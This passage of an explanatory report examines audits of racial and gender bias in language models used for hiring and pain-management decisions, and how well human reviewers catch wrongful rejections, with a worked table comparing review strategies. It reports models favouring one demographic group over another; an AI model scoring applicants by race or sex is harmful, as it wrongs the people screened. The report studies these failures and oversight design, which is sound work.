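*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit that tested each of 14 language models on more than 24,000 pairs of job applications. Older models favoured white applicants. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no racial gap or a gap of 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the newer models favoured women or showed no gender gap. The audit rightly treats a preference in either direction as unfair.

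The evidence from healthcare is less certain. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested four openly available models on six invented cases and found no difference by race or sex that remained significant after statistical correction. But with so few cases, the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. The choice of test can also affect a model's decisions about as much as the person's demographic group does, according to *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026).

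A small bias does less damage than a large one, but is harder for a reviewer to see. Suppose a model screens 500 Black and 500 white job applicants with equally good CVs, and passes one group at a rate three percentage points higher, so that about 15 more people from that group get through. A recruiter could read all 1,000 files without finding one that looked wrong, while an engineer who compared the totals might notice the gap.

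Some errors show up only in the totals, but when the model misreads a payslip, the totals look normal and only someone who opens the file can find the mistake. A customer that only checks individual cases, or only monitors the totals, will miss the errors that the other method would reveal.

### When supervision works better

Reviewers do better when they have information the model lacks. Nevada's appeals referees, for example, hear the witnesses before they see a draft ruling. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study thought their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities. A loan officer who can phone the applicant has a better chance of catching an error than one who sees only the model's summary.

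Having people decide before they see the recommendation also helps. Green cites experiments in which this improved the joint result of human and model, because the reviewer has to form a view before the model can influence it. But the reviewer then does the whole job herself, so the employer saves little or no time on those cases. An employer could do this for a sample of cases to measure how often the model and an independent human disagree.

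Reviewers need enough time to use what they know, and Cigna's doctors didn't have it. But time isn't sufficient, since the Washington participants had about a minute for each qualified candidate and still copied the model. Reviewers also need the authority to overrule a model in order to correct it, but the American judges and the European professionals had that authority and often used it badly.

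Part of the problem may be that nobody tells reviewers what to look for. The professionals in Italy and Germany asked for better guidance on when to override the model, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of that study, recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework for designing oversight in which the first step is to describe the task and its risks. In its hiring example, the risk is that the system underrates an applicant's suitability. A reviewer with that description would know to concentrate on low scores.

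The evidence on explanations is mixed. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect, while the 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when it provided them. Explanations may help most when the model is usually right, and may mislead people when it is wrong.

Both meta-analyses also suggest that dividing the work between the person and the model may improve results. For example, a model could extract the income figures from a loan application while the officer judges whether the applicant can repay. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, and its positive result was not statistically significant. The larger update found a clearer association, but it can't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

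Supervision may also have value beyond the errors it catches. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), people chose between hypothetical hiring systems. A human's involvement made them about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a system when its error rate was 10 or 20 per cent, and 24 points more likely at 30 per cent. If they had wanted the human mainly to correct mistakes, the advantage should have grown as mistakes became more common. They may want a person to answer for the decision. That is a good reason to involve one, but it doesn't help an applicant if that person approves a wrongful rejection.

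### How many wrongful rejections survive

The effect of a reviewer depends on how many of the bad decisions she sees and how many of those she recognises. In the earlier hiring example, the model rejected 800 of 1,000 applicants, 80 of them wrongly. The number of wrongful rejections that survive review is:

80 × (1 − share of wrongful rejections she sees × share of those she recognises)

The table compares three ways to organise the review. In the last column, the employer chooses 40 files by testing each decision for signs of bias. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that checking the 5 per cent of decisions this kind of test marked as most suspect found 55 per cent of the harmed candidates, against 6 per cent for a random check. The figures in that column are based on the assumption that the employer would also find 55 per cent.

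| Wrongful rejections she recognises when she sees them | Reads all 800 | Reads 40 at random | Reads the 40 most suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 survive | 80 survive | 76 survive |
| 50% | 40 survive | 78 survive | 58 survive |
| 90% | 8 survive | 76 survive | 40 survive |

None of the studies above measured this recognition rate for working recruiters, so all three rows are possible. If automation bias is strong, the top row may be the realistic one, and reading every file would then save only eight of the 80 people.

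A careful reader of the 40 most suspect files does as well as a mediocre reader of all 800. The careful review takes three hours and 20 minutes at five minutes per file, half as long as reading all 800 at 30 seconds each. But a test for bias is unlikely to pick out an applicant whose nursing qualification the model failed to recognise, so an employer would still need some random checks. The table also doesn't count applicants the employer saves by correcting a common fault and rerunning the applications.

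It also doesn't include the reviewer's own mistakes. If she wrongly reverses 5 per cent of the 720 correct rejections, 36 unsuitable people get interviews. Those interviews waste a recruiter's time, but a loan officer with the same error rate would lend to 36 people who may not be able to repay.

Review on appeal corrects the fewest wrongful rejections unless applicants appeal often. If 5 per cent of the 80 wrongly rejected applicants appeal, the rate Cigna expected among its patients, the reviewer sees only four of them, and 76 wrongful rejections stand even if she corrects all four.
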